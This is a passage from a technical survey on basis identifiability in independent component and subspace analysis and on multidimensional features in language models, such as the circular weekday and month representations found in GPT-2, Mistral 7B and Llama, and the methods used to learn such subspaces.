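$$\mathbb{E}[s_i s_j^{d-1}] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[s_j^{d-1}\,\mathbb{E}[s_i \mid s_j]\bigr] = 0,$$

and the matching cumulants vanish as well. This pattern is looser than the previous ones. With three sources, a fourth-order tensor has 15 distinct entries, of which independence allows 3 to be nonzero, reflectional invariance 6 and pairwise mean independence 9.

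The main theorem of Ribot and colleagues is that pairwise mean independent sources are generically identifiable up to order and scale. Mesters and Zwiernik had conjectured the underlying algebraic statement and proved it for two sources. Ribot and colleagues also show that any pattern between the diagonal one and the one for pairwise mean independence is enough for generic identifiability, so new models in this range don't need a new proof.

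The fourth-order case with two sources shows where the theorem applies. Write $a = \kappa_{1111}$, $b = \kappa_{1122}$ and $c = \kappa_{2222}$, with $\kappa_{1112} = \kappa_{1222} = 0$. The excess kurtosis along the direction at angle $\theta$ to the first axis is

$$f(\theta) = a\cos^4\theta + 6b\cos^2\theta\sin^2\theta + c\sin^4\theta.$$

A pair of perpendicular axes fits the pattern exactly when $f$ has zero slope along both. The slope is

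$$f'(\theta) = -\sin 2\theta\,\bigl[(a-c) + (a+c-6b)\cos 2\theta\bigr].$$

It vanishes along the original axes because $\sin 2\theta = 0$ there. For any other pair of axes, the bracket must vanish at both $\theta$ and $\theta + 90°$. Since $\cos 2\theta$ changes sign between these two angles, both terms in the bracket must be zero, so $a = c$. If the two fourth cumulants differ, the original axes are the only solution. If they are equal, axes turned by 45° always fit too, and if $a = 3b$ as well, every basis fits.

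For any number of sources, the fourth cumulant determines the axes if and only if the values $\kappa_{iiii}$ are all different. The third cumulant determines them if and only if at most one $\kappa_{iii}$ is zero. The criteria for higher orders are more complicated polynomials, and Ribot and colleagues do not determine which distributions leave the axes ambiguous when cumulants of all orders are available.

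Non-Gaussianity alone is thus no longer enough to fix the basis. Two independent uniform sources are identifiable under independence, but both have fourth cumulant −1.2. After their square is rotated by 45°, the coordinates are dependent but still pairwise mean independent, so both bases satisfy the weaker assumption. A spherically symmetric block satisfies it in every basis. The weekday heptagon has the same kurtosis in every direction, so it also fails the fourth-order test.

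Suppose the assumption is weakened further, so that for two sources only $\kappa_{1222} = 0$ is known. The kurtosis must then have zero slope at the second axis, but its slope at the first is unrestricted. The directions of highest and lowest kurtosis both qualify as a second axis, and they are generally not perpendicular, so they lead to different bases. Ribot and colleagues conclude that generic identifiability fails at every order from three upwards if even one of the conditions is dropped. The argument holds at even orders but does not carry over directly to odd orders, where the highest and lowest values lie in opposite directions along the same line. For example, a third cumulant whose polynomial is $x^2y + y^3$ equals $\sin\theta$ on the unit circle, so only one line qualifies as the second axis.

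### Two sources with a shared scale

A small example shows what the weaker assumption adds to ISA. Let

$$s_1 = \sigma e_1, \qquad s_2 = \sigma e_2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is $\tfrac12$ or $\tfrac32$ with equal probability, $e_1$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $e_2$ is a standard Gaussian, and all three are independent. Both sources have unit variance because $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = 1$.

The sources are clearly dependent. Since $|s_1| = \sigma$, the first source reveals whether the variance of the second is currently $\tfrac12$ or $\tfrac32$. It does not reveal the sign of $s_2$, and $s_2$ does not reveal the sign of $s_1$, so both conditional expectations are zero and the pair is pairwise mean independent. The fourth cumulants follow from $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^4] = \tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac14 + \tfrac94\bigr) = 1.25$:

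$$\begin{aligned}
\kappa_{1111} &= 1.25 \cdot 1 - 3 = -1.75,\\
\kappa_{2222} &= 1.25 \cdot 3 - 3 = 0.75,\\
\kappa_{1122} &= 1.25 - 1 = 0.25.
\end{aligned}$$

The first two values differ, so the axes are identified. Substituting all three into the formula for the kurtosis gives

$$f(\theta) = 0.75 - 2.5\cos^4\theta,$$

which has zero slope only along the two original axes.

| Angle from the first axis | Excess kurtosis |
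|---|---|
| 0° | −1.75 |
| 30° | −0.66 |
| 45° | 0.13 |
| 60° | 0.59 |
| 90° | 0.75 |

The same result proves that the block is irreducible. If a linear map could split the plane into two independent parts, then after whitening those parts would be independent coordinates along perpendicular axes. Independent coordinates are pairwise mean independent, so these axes would have to be the original ones, but $s_1$ and $s_2$ are dependent. ISA therefore treats the plane as a single block and does not determine a basis within it, and no basis satisfies ICA's assumption. Pairwise mean independence determines the basis up to order and sign.

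This depends on $e_1$ and $e_2$ having different distributions. Keeping the same $\sigma$ but changing them gives the following results at order four:

| Distributions of $e_1$ and $e_2$ | Fourth cumulants | Bases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip and Gaussian | −1.75 and 0.75 | The original one |
| Two coin flips | −1.75 and −1.75 | The original one and one turned by 45° |
| Two Gaussians | 0.75 and 0.75 | All |

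An ICA algorithm could still find the right axes in the first case. One common objective is the sum of the squared diagonal entries of the fourth cumulant. Here it is 3.63 in the original basis, 0.03 at 45° and never higher than 3.63 in between. Ribot and colleagues show that the true axes of pairwise mean independent sources are always stationary points of this objective, but another basis can have a higher value when the off-diagonal cumulants are large. They tested this on two-source distributions ranging from independent to strongly dependent. Even with a million samples, the ICA methods returned the wrong axes over roughly the most dependent two-fifths of the range. Their own algorithm, which searches directly for the zeros of the weaker pattern, recovered the axes throughout.

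The search takes more computation as the number of sources grows. Its objective has many local minima, and the number of random starting points needed was on the order of $10^{n-2}$ for $n$ sources. That is manageable for a plane or a three-dimensional block that ISA has already separated, but ten sources would need about a hundred million starting points.

Ribot and colleagues also applied the algorithms to a recording of brain activity from 64 electrodes, reduced to its five largest principal components. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the estimated tensor was from the patterns implied by pairwise mean independence and by full independence. The distance from pairwise mean independence was 0.09 with their algorithm, only slightly below the 0.10 from the best run of an ICA version of the same search, compared with 0.34 for JADE and 0.41 for FastICA. The distance from full independence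 was at least 0.54 for every method. Pairwise mean independence therefore describes this recording much better than full independence does, although some improvement was inevitable because it allows many more nonzero entries. One of the recovered components matched the person's eye blinks, a known source of interference in such recordings.

### Varimax and the meaning of a chosen basis

Axes obtained in this way are arguably only as meaningful as the assumption that selects them. Psychologists debated this point in factor analysis long before ICA existed. Factor analysis explains the scores $x$ on many tests by a few unobserved factors $f$, with $x = \Lambda f + \varepsilon$, where the entries of $\Lambda$ are called loadings and $\varepsilon$ is noise specific to each test. If the factors are uncorrelated with unit variance, the covariance of the scores is $\Lambda\Lambda^{\mathsf T}$ plus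 the covariance of the noise. Replacing $\Lambda$ by $\Lambda Q^{\mathsf T}$ for any orthogonal $Q$ leaves this covariance unchanged, so the covariance does not determine the axes.

Henry Kaiser proposed a rule for choosing them in 1958. His varimax rotation maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each factor, summed over the factors. This favours factors that have large loadings on a few tests and small ones on the rest. Consider two verbal and two numerical tests with the following loadings:

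| Test | Verbal factor | Numerical factor | General factor | Contrast factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Reading | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.35 |
| Algebra | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.35 |

The last two columns are the first two rotated by 45°, and both pairs imply the same correlations between tests. The varimax criterion is 0.15 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so varimax chooses the first, which has separate verbal and numerical abilities. Charles Spearman believed that a general intelligence affects all tests, whereas Louis Thurstone argued for several distinct abilities. The varimax result agrees with Thurstone because the criterion is higher when factors affect few tests, but the scores themselves provide no evidence for either view.

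Data can contradict pairwise mean independence but not varimax, which has a maximum for any table of loadings. For $n$ sources, the fourth-order pattern imposes $n(n-1)$ conditions, but a rotation has only $n(n-1)/2$ angles. In the plane there are two conditions and one angle, so for most distributions no basis fits. If one does fit, it reflects a regularity in the data that the analyst could not have produced by choosing the axes.

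A good fit still doesn't establish what the axes mean, because two assumptions can both be true and select different axes. One example is a uniform distribution over a square frame, the region between two squares with the same centre and parallel sides. No linear map splits this distribution into independent parts, since two independent coordinates would fill the hole or leave gaps elsewhere. The density depends only on the larger absolute coordinate (the limit of the $L_p$ norm for large $p$) if the axes are parallel to the sides, and only on the sum of the absolute coordinates (the $L_1$ norm) if they pass through the corners. Two analysts who each assume a different one of these forms would both find a perfect fit, with axes 45° apart. More data would not resolve the disagreement, and neither would requiring pairwise mean independence, which holds in both bases.

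A particular basis is therefore best justified when the assumption behind it has support from outside the data being analysed. Mesters and Zwiernik discuss an example from economics, in which shocks to demand and shocks to supply both affect the price of a good and the quantity sold. Economic theory suggests that neither kind of shock should predict the average value of the other, but it gives no reason to expect their variances to be unrelated, so it supports mean independence but not full independence. Theory also implies that the quantity demanded falls as the price rises while the quantity supplied increases, which settles the order and signs that the cumulants leave open. If an outside event moved demand and supply together, the mean-independence assumption would be wrong. An algorithm would still return two axes, but an economist could no longer interpret them as demand and supply.

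## Multidimensional features in language models, 2024

Much interpretability research had assumed that a language model represents each concept along a single direction in its activation space. In 2024, Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some concepts need a plane or a larger subspace. Their main examples were the days of the week and the months of the year. To make the claim precise, they needed a test that distinguishes an irreducible two-dimensional concept from two one-dimensional concepts lying in the same plane.

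### Separable features and mixtures

Engels and colleagues define a $d$-dimensional feature as a function $f$ that assigns a vector of $d$ numbers to each input in a subset of the model's inputs, where the feature is said to be active. For instance, a weekday feature is active only on text that names a day. The values of $f$ on its active inputs follow a probability distribution.

A feature is reducible if some orthogonal matrix $R$ and some shift $c$ split it into two parts, $Rf + c = (a, b)$, that meet at least one of two conditions. The feature is *separable* if the parts are independent, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. It is a *mixture* if

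$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b), \qquad 0 < w < 1,$$

where the two terms do not overlap. The factor $\delta(b)$ puts all probability at $b = 0$, so on a fraction $w$ of the inputs the feature uses only the coordinates in $a$. Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as a separable feature of place names. Their example of a mixture is the breed of a dog, encoded with one coordinate per breed, of which exactly one is nonzero.

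Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two indices:

$$S(f) = \min_R I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ \mathbb{P}\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information between the two parts of a feature over all rotations. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other and is zero if they are independent. In a plane, the mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a straight line. A high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$ suggest that a feature needs both dimensions.

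Engels and colleagues compute $S$ for a plane by trying 1,000 rotation angles, estimating mutual information at each angle by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid, and keeping the lowest value. They find the band for $M_\epsilon$ by gradient descent, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Spreading a small sample over 1,600 cells tends to overstate mutual information, so a feature with few data points can look less separable than it is.

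The mixture condition is awkward for features with only a few possible values. A line through two corners of the weekday heptagon holds two sevenths of the probability, and the other five corners lie off it, so the formula, taken literally, classifies the heptagon as a mixture. Engels and colleagues also describe the condition in words, as $a$ and $b$ never being active at the same time. The heptagon does not meet this stricter version, because all seven corners would have to lie on two perpendicular lines and no line passes through more than two of them.

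### Comparison with Theis's definition

Theis calls a random vector irreducible if no invertible linear map splits off an independent part. Engels and colleagues allow only orthogonal maps, which makes fewer features separable. Let $u$ and $v$ be independent and uniform on the same interval, and let $f = (u, u+v)$. Subtracting the first coordinate from the second recovers $(u, v)$, so $f$ is reducible under Theis's definition. But the values of $f$ fill a parallelogram whose sides meet at 45°, and no rotation turns it into the rectangle that independent uniform coordinates would fill. $f$ is also not a mixture, because every straight line has probability zero. It is therefore irreducible under the definition of Engels and colleagues.

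Their separability index is more lenient than the definition. The lowest mutual information occurs when one axis runs along the longer side of the parallelogram. The coordinates are then proportional to $2u+v$ and $v$, and with $h$ for entropy,

$$I = h(2u+v) - h(2u) = \tfrac14 \text{ nat} \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}.$$

In their synthetic examples, Engels and colleagues treat values below 0.5 bits as a sign that a feature is probably separable. The index would therefore suggest the same classification as Theis's definition.

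The mixture condition has the opposite effect and makes more features reducible. For example, three equally likely dog breeds that form a triangle are a mixture, because two breeds lie on one line and the third lies off it. The triangle is still irreducible in Theis's sense because it has a prime number of points, like the heptagon.

| Distribution | Engels and colleagues | Theis |
|---|---|---|
| Filled square | Reducible | Reducible |
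| Parallelogram $(u, u+v)$ | Irreducible | Reducible |
| Three corners of a triangle | Reducible | Irreducible |
| Filled disc | Irreducible | Irreducible |

After whitening, orthogonal maps can separate everything that invertible maps can, including the parallelogram, because any map that splits whitened data into independent parts can be taken to be orthogonal, as in ISA. Engels and colleagues only centre the data and divide by a single overall scale, which doesn't change the parallelogram's shape.

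The two definitions also assume different models of the data. Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sum of features drawn from a set much larger than its number of coordinates. Only a few features are active at once, and their subspaces are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. Theis's uniqueness theorem assumes an invertible mixing matrix, so it does not guarantee that such features are unique.

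### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

An SAE's dictionary consists of single directions, but groups of them can reveal a plane. Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle. An SAE with ten dictionary directions distributed them around the circle and used only some of them for each point. They comment that there is "no natural/canonical choice of feature directions" here. Neighbouring directions around the circle are similar, so clustering a dictionary by similarity can find the plane. In a second test, with two circles in perpendicular planes, clustering separated the two sets of directions exactly.

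Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary directions from language models by the angles between them, rebuilt the activations using only one group at a time, and inspected the results with PCA. In GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of the clusters. Three clusters showed circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in calendar order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured the overall intensity of the feature, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

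The two indices gave some support to what the researchers had seen by eye. Ranking the 1,000 clusters by $S(1 - M_\epsilon)$ put those for days, months and years 9th, 28th and 15th. Combining the indices differently moved months down to 105th. Many of the other high-ranking clusters had no obvious interpretation.

In Mistral 7B, a similar search through 65,536 directions at layer 8 gave about 2,700 clusters, and the researchers inspected roughly 2,000 of them. They found the days and months again but no other clear multidimensional features. They were unsure whether such features are rare, mostly have more than two dimensions, or are hard to recognise. The Mistral circles also contained other words in plausible places, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

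### Changing the day inside the model

A circle in the activations could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and similar questions about months.

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
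| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but performed at about chance level, so having a circle does not mean a model can calculate with it.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the word for the day or month in the following way:

1. They reduced the activations at that word to their five largest principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the unit circle. Monday went to angle 0, Tuesday to $2\pi/7$, and so on.
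2. They replaced the activation's position on the circle with that of a different day.
3. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of the original day remained at that word.
4. They let the model finish and compared its scores for the original answer and for the answer that the new day implied.

There were 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. Changing the circle usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

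The plane from the SAE clusters worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the weekday prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the score for the original answer minus that for the new one averaged −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the fitted plane, typically making the new answer about 7 and 13 times as probable as the original, respectively. When Engels and colleagues reused the layer-8 planes at layer 6, the average difference was still −2.32 with the SAE plane, but it was 0.03 with the fitted plane, which had no useful effect. The SAE plane may have transferred better because the SAE had learned from general text instead of 49 similar questions.

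These experiments show that the model can identify the day in a question from the plane alone, though it may normally use other information as well. They don't single out particular axes in the plane, because if Engels and colleagues had placed Thursday at angle 0, the fitted map and its target points would have rotated together, and the intervention would have written the same vectors into the model.

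They also tried positions that no day occupies, varying the radius from 0 to 2 and the angle in 100 steps. Mistral 7B's answers suggested that the angle encodes the day.

### Addition, discrete days and the origin of the circles

Small networks trained only on modular addition can add by combining angles on a circle, and Engels and colleagues thought the larger models might do something similar. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) confirmed that Llama-3.1-8B has circular representations at the word for the day or month, but found that it adds by a different mechanism. When asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, then converts 14 to February.

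When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of an activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from a month question into an addition problem produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were too large by exactly 100) and never produced a month. The model combined its two inputs at layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Removing just 28 neurons from layer 18 reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

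This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, because changing the day on the circle changes one of the numbers to be added. But it rules out Llama-3.1-8B reaching the answer by rotating around the weekday circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, so Mistral 7B could work differently.

A second question is whether positions between the days on the ring represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but they were at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed Llama-3.1-8B's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size off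 the ring, along the difference between late and early, changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues concluded that the ring consists of seven discrete states. When they moved an early-layer activation around it at constant speed, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Later layers were more sensitive to movement along the ring between days than at the days themselves, by a factor of 3.7 in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.7 in Mistral 7B and only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Prompts that divided the probability evenly between two days moved activations 21 to 27% closer to the centre, along the direction of one of the two days, rather than onto the arc between them.

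The evidence for seven discrete states is fairly strong for text that names a day, but it doesn't cover other words. In their sample of web text, Gupta and colleagues analysed excerpts ending in one of the seven names and used excerpts ending in other capitalised words only as controls, so it remains unclear whether "weekend" sits between Saturday and Sunday, as it did in Mistral's SAE cluster. Discrete states also weaken part of the original argument, because Engels and colleagues had noted that a continuous circle would have a lower mixture index.

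The circles themselves probably come from statistics of language. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied simple models that learn word vectors from how often pairs of words occur near each other. They proved that if this frequency depends only on the interval between two months, the word vectors have coordinates of the form

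$$\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\theta_k,\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\theta_k,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos 2\theta_k,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin 2\theta_k,\ \dots$$

up to a common factor, where $\theta_k$ is the position of month $k$ in the year. The largest pair of coordinates forms the visible circle. Both members of a pair have the same variance, so PCA has no preferred axes in that plane. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model both matched the prediction well. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries and recovers the circle of months as a special case.

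With such an origin, a model can acquire a circle without any need for calendar arithmetic, as GPT-2 apparently did.

### Circle or ellipse

The same loop can be a circle under one inner product and an ellipse under another. An inner product $\langle x, y\rangle = x^{\mathsf T}My$, with $M$ symmetric and positive definite, defines lengths and angles. The usual choice is $M = I$. With $M = \mathrm{diag}(m_1, m_2)$, the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ has squared length $m_1\cos^2\theta + m_2\sin^2\theta$, which is the same for every $\theta$ only if $m_1 = m_2$.

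Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training does not determine the inner product at a model's output. The model turns a text $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$ and has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^{\mathsf T}\gamma(y))$. For any invertible $A$, replacing $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ by $A^{-\mathsf T}\lambda$ leaves every probability unchanged, because

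$$(A^{-\mathsf T}\lambda)^{\mathsf T}(A\gamma) = \lambda^{\mathsf T}\gamma.$$

As in $x = (AL^{-1})(Ls)$, an invertible linear map applied to one half of a model's final step can be undone in the other half. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so turning a circle into an ellipse this way leaves the objective unchanged.

Park and colleagues propose to settle the matter with an assumption about meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other, as a word's language and its grammatical gender can. A *causal inner product* makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. This requirement imposes $d(d-1)/2$ conditions on the $d(d+1)/2$ free entries of $M$, which leaves $d$ of them open. If separable concepts are also uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, one solution is

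$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}.$$

Park and colleagues chose this solution but had no principle for preferring it to the others. It amounts to whitening the word vectors.

In LLaMA-2, most pairs among 27 tested concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but this is modest evidence. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, cite earlier work arguing that nearly perpendicular directions are common in high dimensions and that whitening can itself produce them. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) reports that, across 17 models, directions derived from the causal inner product brought no measurable benefit when translating representations between languages. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* gives some support to the ordinary inner product, arguing that gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly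 perpendicular under it, even though the training objective does not require this.

Park and colleagues did not extend their inner product to intermediate layers, where the weekday circles are, so results about those circles depend on a choice of inner product, usually the ordinary one. Yao and colleagues classify common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Every invertible linear map takes subspaces to subspaces of the same dimension. Measuring angles requires an inner product up to scale, and measuring lengths also requires its scale. The weekday plane and the order of the days around the loop do not depend on the choice of inner product, but equal radii and equal angles do. The linear map that Engels and colleagues fitted to the unit circle can stretch the plane, so it could fit well even if the activations formed an ellipse.

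However, an unsuitable inner product does not explain why the days are unevenly spaced in Llama-3.1-8B. Based on the variances that Gupta and colleagues report, the ring is less than 10% longer in one direction than in the other. Stretching a regular heptagon by that much would give gaps between about 47° and 57°, but the actual gaps range from 44° to 60°.

Whitening can even make the ring disappear. The average activations of the seven days generally span six dimensions. When applied to days, the formula of Karkada and colleagues divides these dimensions into three planes with different variances, and the ring is visible in the plane with the largest variance. Whitening all six dimensions together makes the variances equal, so the seven points form a regular simplex, in which every pair of days is the same distance apart. ISA would also treat the six dimensions as one block, because the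 points would have to form a grid to split into independent parts, and seven points cannot. Independence alone therefore does not identify the weekday plane, and the researchers who found it relied on variance or on angles between SAE directions.

### Seven evenly spaced points

Suppose that an analyst has the plane and wants a basis in it. Let the days be equally likely and evenly spaced on the unit circle, at angles $\varphi_k = 2\pi k/7$. The coordinate along the direction $\theta$ is $y = \cos(\varphi_k - \theta)$. Its $n$-th power is a sum of terms $\cos(m(\varphi_k - \theta))$, where $m$ runs through $n, n-2, n-4$ and so on. Averaging over the seven days removes every term in which $m$ is not a multiple of 7. For $n \leq 6$, only the constant term $m = 0$ can remain, so

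$$\mathbb{E}[y^2] = \tfrac12, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y^4] = \tfrac38, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y^6] = \tfrac{5}{16},$$

and the odd moments up to the fifth are zero. None of these depends on $\theta$. Whitening multiplies $y$ by $\sqrt2$, which gives an excess kurtosis of $4\cdot\tfrac38 - 3 = -1.5$ in every direction. A method that uses moments or cumulants up to order four, or even six, has no basis to find. The first moment that varies is the seventh:

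$$\mathbb{E}[y^7] = \frac{\cos 7\theta}{64}.$$

It is largest in the directions of the seven days, which are all equally good.

The separability index uses the whole distribution and leads to the same seven directions. At most angles, either coordinate alone determines the day, and the mutual information is $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits. If one axis passes through a day, the other six form three pairs with equal coordinates along it, and the mutual information falls to 1.95 bits. The data support Monday's direction and Thursday's equally well as the first axis. Pairwise mean independence doesn't help, because no basis satisfies it. If one axis passes through Monday, the other coordinate has mean zero at every position along that axis, but it also determines that position, so mean independence holds in only one direction.

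Real data would break the tie because some days appear more often than others, which has little to do with the calendar. Suppose Friday is twice as common as each of the other days. The variance is then 0.547 along Friday's direction and 0.438 perpendicular to it, so PCA puts its first axis through Friday. After whitening, the kurtosis also differs between these two directions, and a fourth-order method selects the same axes. In a corpus that mentions Sunday most often, such as one with many church notices, the first axis might go through Sunday instead.

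Noise can have the same effect if it is stronger along one line. Whitening then shrinks the day signal along that line, and the direction of the noise determines the axes. The last row of the table adds noise with half the variance of the day signal along one line only. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction leaves the kurtosis equal in every direction.

| Case | Selected axes | Excess kurtosis along them |
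|---|---|---|
| Equally likely days, no noise | None | −1.50 in every direction |
| Friday twice as common | Through Friday, and perpendicular to it | −1.52 and −1.29 |
| Noise along one line | Perpendicular to the noise, and along it | −1.50 and −0.67 |

This noise was substantial in the web text that Gupta and colleagues sampled. Activations for the same weekday scattered around their average by 0.65 times the ring's radius, mainly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. Comparing the seven days within the same context removed these shared shifts and reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius.

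## Learning subspaces from activations and reading them, 2025 to 2026

Engels and colleagues found the weekday planes by clustering the single directions that SAEs had learned. Newer methods learn subspaces directly. One looks for subspaces that are as independent as possible, as ISA does, while others assume that only a few subspaces are active at a time. The choice of assumption affects which features share a subspace and whether any uniqueness theorem applies. None of these methods determines a basis inside a subspace, so anyone plotting a position there still has to choose one.

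### A partition of the whole space

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, propose the method closest to ISA. It learns an orthogonal matrix $R$ that rotates the activation space, then cuts the rotated coordinates into groups. Let $R_s$ be the rows of $R$ that belong to group $s$, and let $h_1, \dots, h_N$ be the activations. Training minimises the average distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour, measured separately within each group:

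$$\frac1N\sum_{s}\sum_{n}\min_{m\neq n}\,\lVert R_s(h_n-h_m)\rVert.$$

Suppose features come in groups, with at most one feature per group active at a time. If a subspace holds a single group, its points lie on only a few lines, so each point has a close neighbour. If a subspace mixes two groups, the points spread over all combinations of their features and lie further apart.

The link to ISA is the total correlation, $\sum_s H(R_sh) - H(h)$, where $H$ is entropy. It is zero exactly when the groups of coordinates are independent. Rotations do not change $H(h)$, so minimising the total correlation means minimising the sum of the groups' entropies, and small distances between neighbours correspond to low entropy. This correspondence is loose because the standard nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy takes the logarithm of each distance and multiplies it by the dimension of the subspace, and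 this loss does neither. Huang and Hahn tried taking the logarithm and saw no benefit.

Replacing $R_s$ with $QR_s$, where $Q$ is orthogonal, changes none of the distances. The loss is therefore unchanged by rotations within a subspace, as is the ISA likelihood of Hyvärinen and Hoyer.

The algorithm chooses the subspace sizes by starting with many small subspaces of equal size and merging some of them during training. It estimates the mutual information between each pair and merges pairs that remain too dependent. A pairwise test can miss dependence that involves three subspaces at once, as with the two coin flips and their product. The algorithm also never splits a subspace, and in language models Huang and Hahn started from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, so a feature as small as the weekday plane would have to share a subspace with other features.

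In a toy problem, a small network learned to compress 40 features, in two groups of 20, into 12 coordinates. The network placed the two groups in perpendicular subspaces, and the method recovered both six-dimensional subspaces from the compressed vectors alone. On toy problems with 160 and 400 features, the result was close but imperfect because the search sometimes got stuck with two groups mixed in one subspace. In the 40-feature problem, the average distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.011 while some subspaces were still mixed and 0.004 after they had separated, so comparing this loss across several runs is a sensible precaution.

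### Block-sparse featurizers

The interpretability company Goodfire released a method based on sparsity in June 2026. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, assume that an activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional shapes, each lying in its own subspace. With activations written as row vectors, the model is

$$x = \sum_{g\in S} z_gD_g + \varepsilon.$$

Here $S$ is the small set of active blocks. The frame $D_g$ is a matrix with $b$ orthonormal rows that span the subspace of block $g$, the code $z_g$ holds the $b$ coordinates of the point, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. For any orthogonal $Q$,

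$$z_gD_g = (z_gQ^{\mathsf T})(QD_g).$$

The rotated code and frame describe the activation equally well, which is the within-block freedom of whitened ISA.

Fel and colleagues argue that a penalty on the code should not depend on this arbitrary choice of frame. A rotation can turn $z_g$ into any other vector of the same length, so a penalty that is independent of the frame can depend on $z_g$ only through its norm $\lVert z_g\rVert$.

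They also derive such a penalty from a probability model. Each block is active with probability $\pi$, and an active code is uniformly distributed in a ball of radius $R$ with volume $v$. An inactive block adds $\log(1-\pi)$ to the log-probability of the code, and an active one adds $\log\pi - \log v$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable code for a fixed dictionary $D$ minimises

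$$\tfrac12\lVert x - zD\rVert^2 + \lambda\cdot(\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\log\frac{(1-\pi)\,v}{\pi}.$$

The position inside an active block adds no penalty because the derivation uses a ball, which has no preferred axes. A cube would lead to the same count of active blocks but would confine the codes to a region with preferred axes. The derivation therefore gives no evidence that a network treats all directions in a block alike.

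Finding the best set of blocks exactly is intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues train three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers. The "vanilla" version computes all codes with a linear encoder and keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms. The Grassmannian version does the same but requires orthonormal frames and uses the transposed dictionary as its encoder. The group lasso version shrinks every block's norm by a threshold and sets blocks with norms below the threshold to zero. Unlike a basic SAE, none of them sets negative coordinates to zero. Doing so would confine the codes in a plane to one quadrant, so a rotation within the plane would change the model.

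They recommend two quantities for reading a trained block. The norm $\lVert z_g\rVert$ measures how strongly the concept is present. To find the position within the concept, they run PCA on the block's contributions $z_gD_g$ over many inputs and use the resulting coordinates. In images, they colour each patch by its first three coordinates. The norm alone can be informative. In the vision model DINOv3, the norm of one block followed the amount of light on a rendered object as the sun moved around it.

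### Recovery on synthetic data

Fel and colleagues tested the featurizers on sums of known shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and single directions. They matched each shape to the block that best predicted when it was present, then measured how much of the variance in the shape's contribution the block reproduced.

| Method | Share of variance recovered ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Best achievable | 0.99 |
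| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| Ordinary SAE | about 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 |

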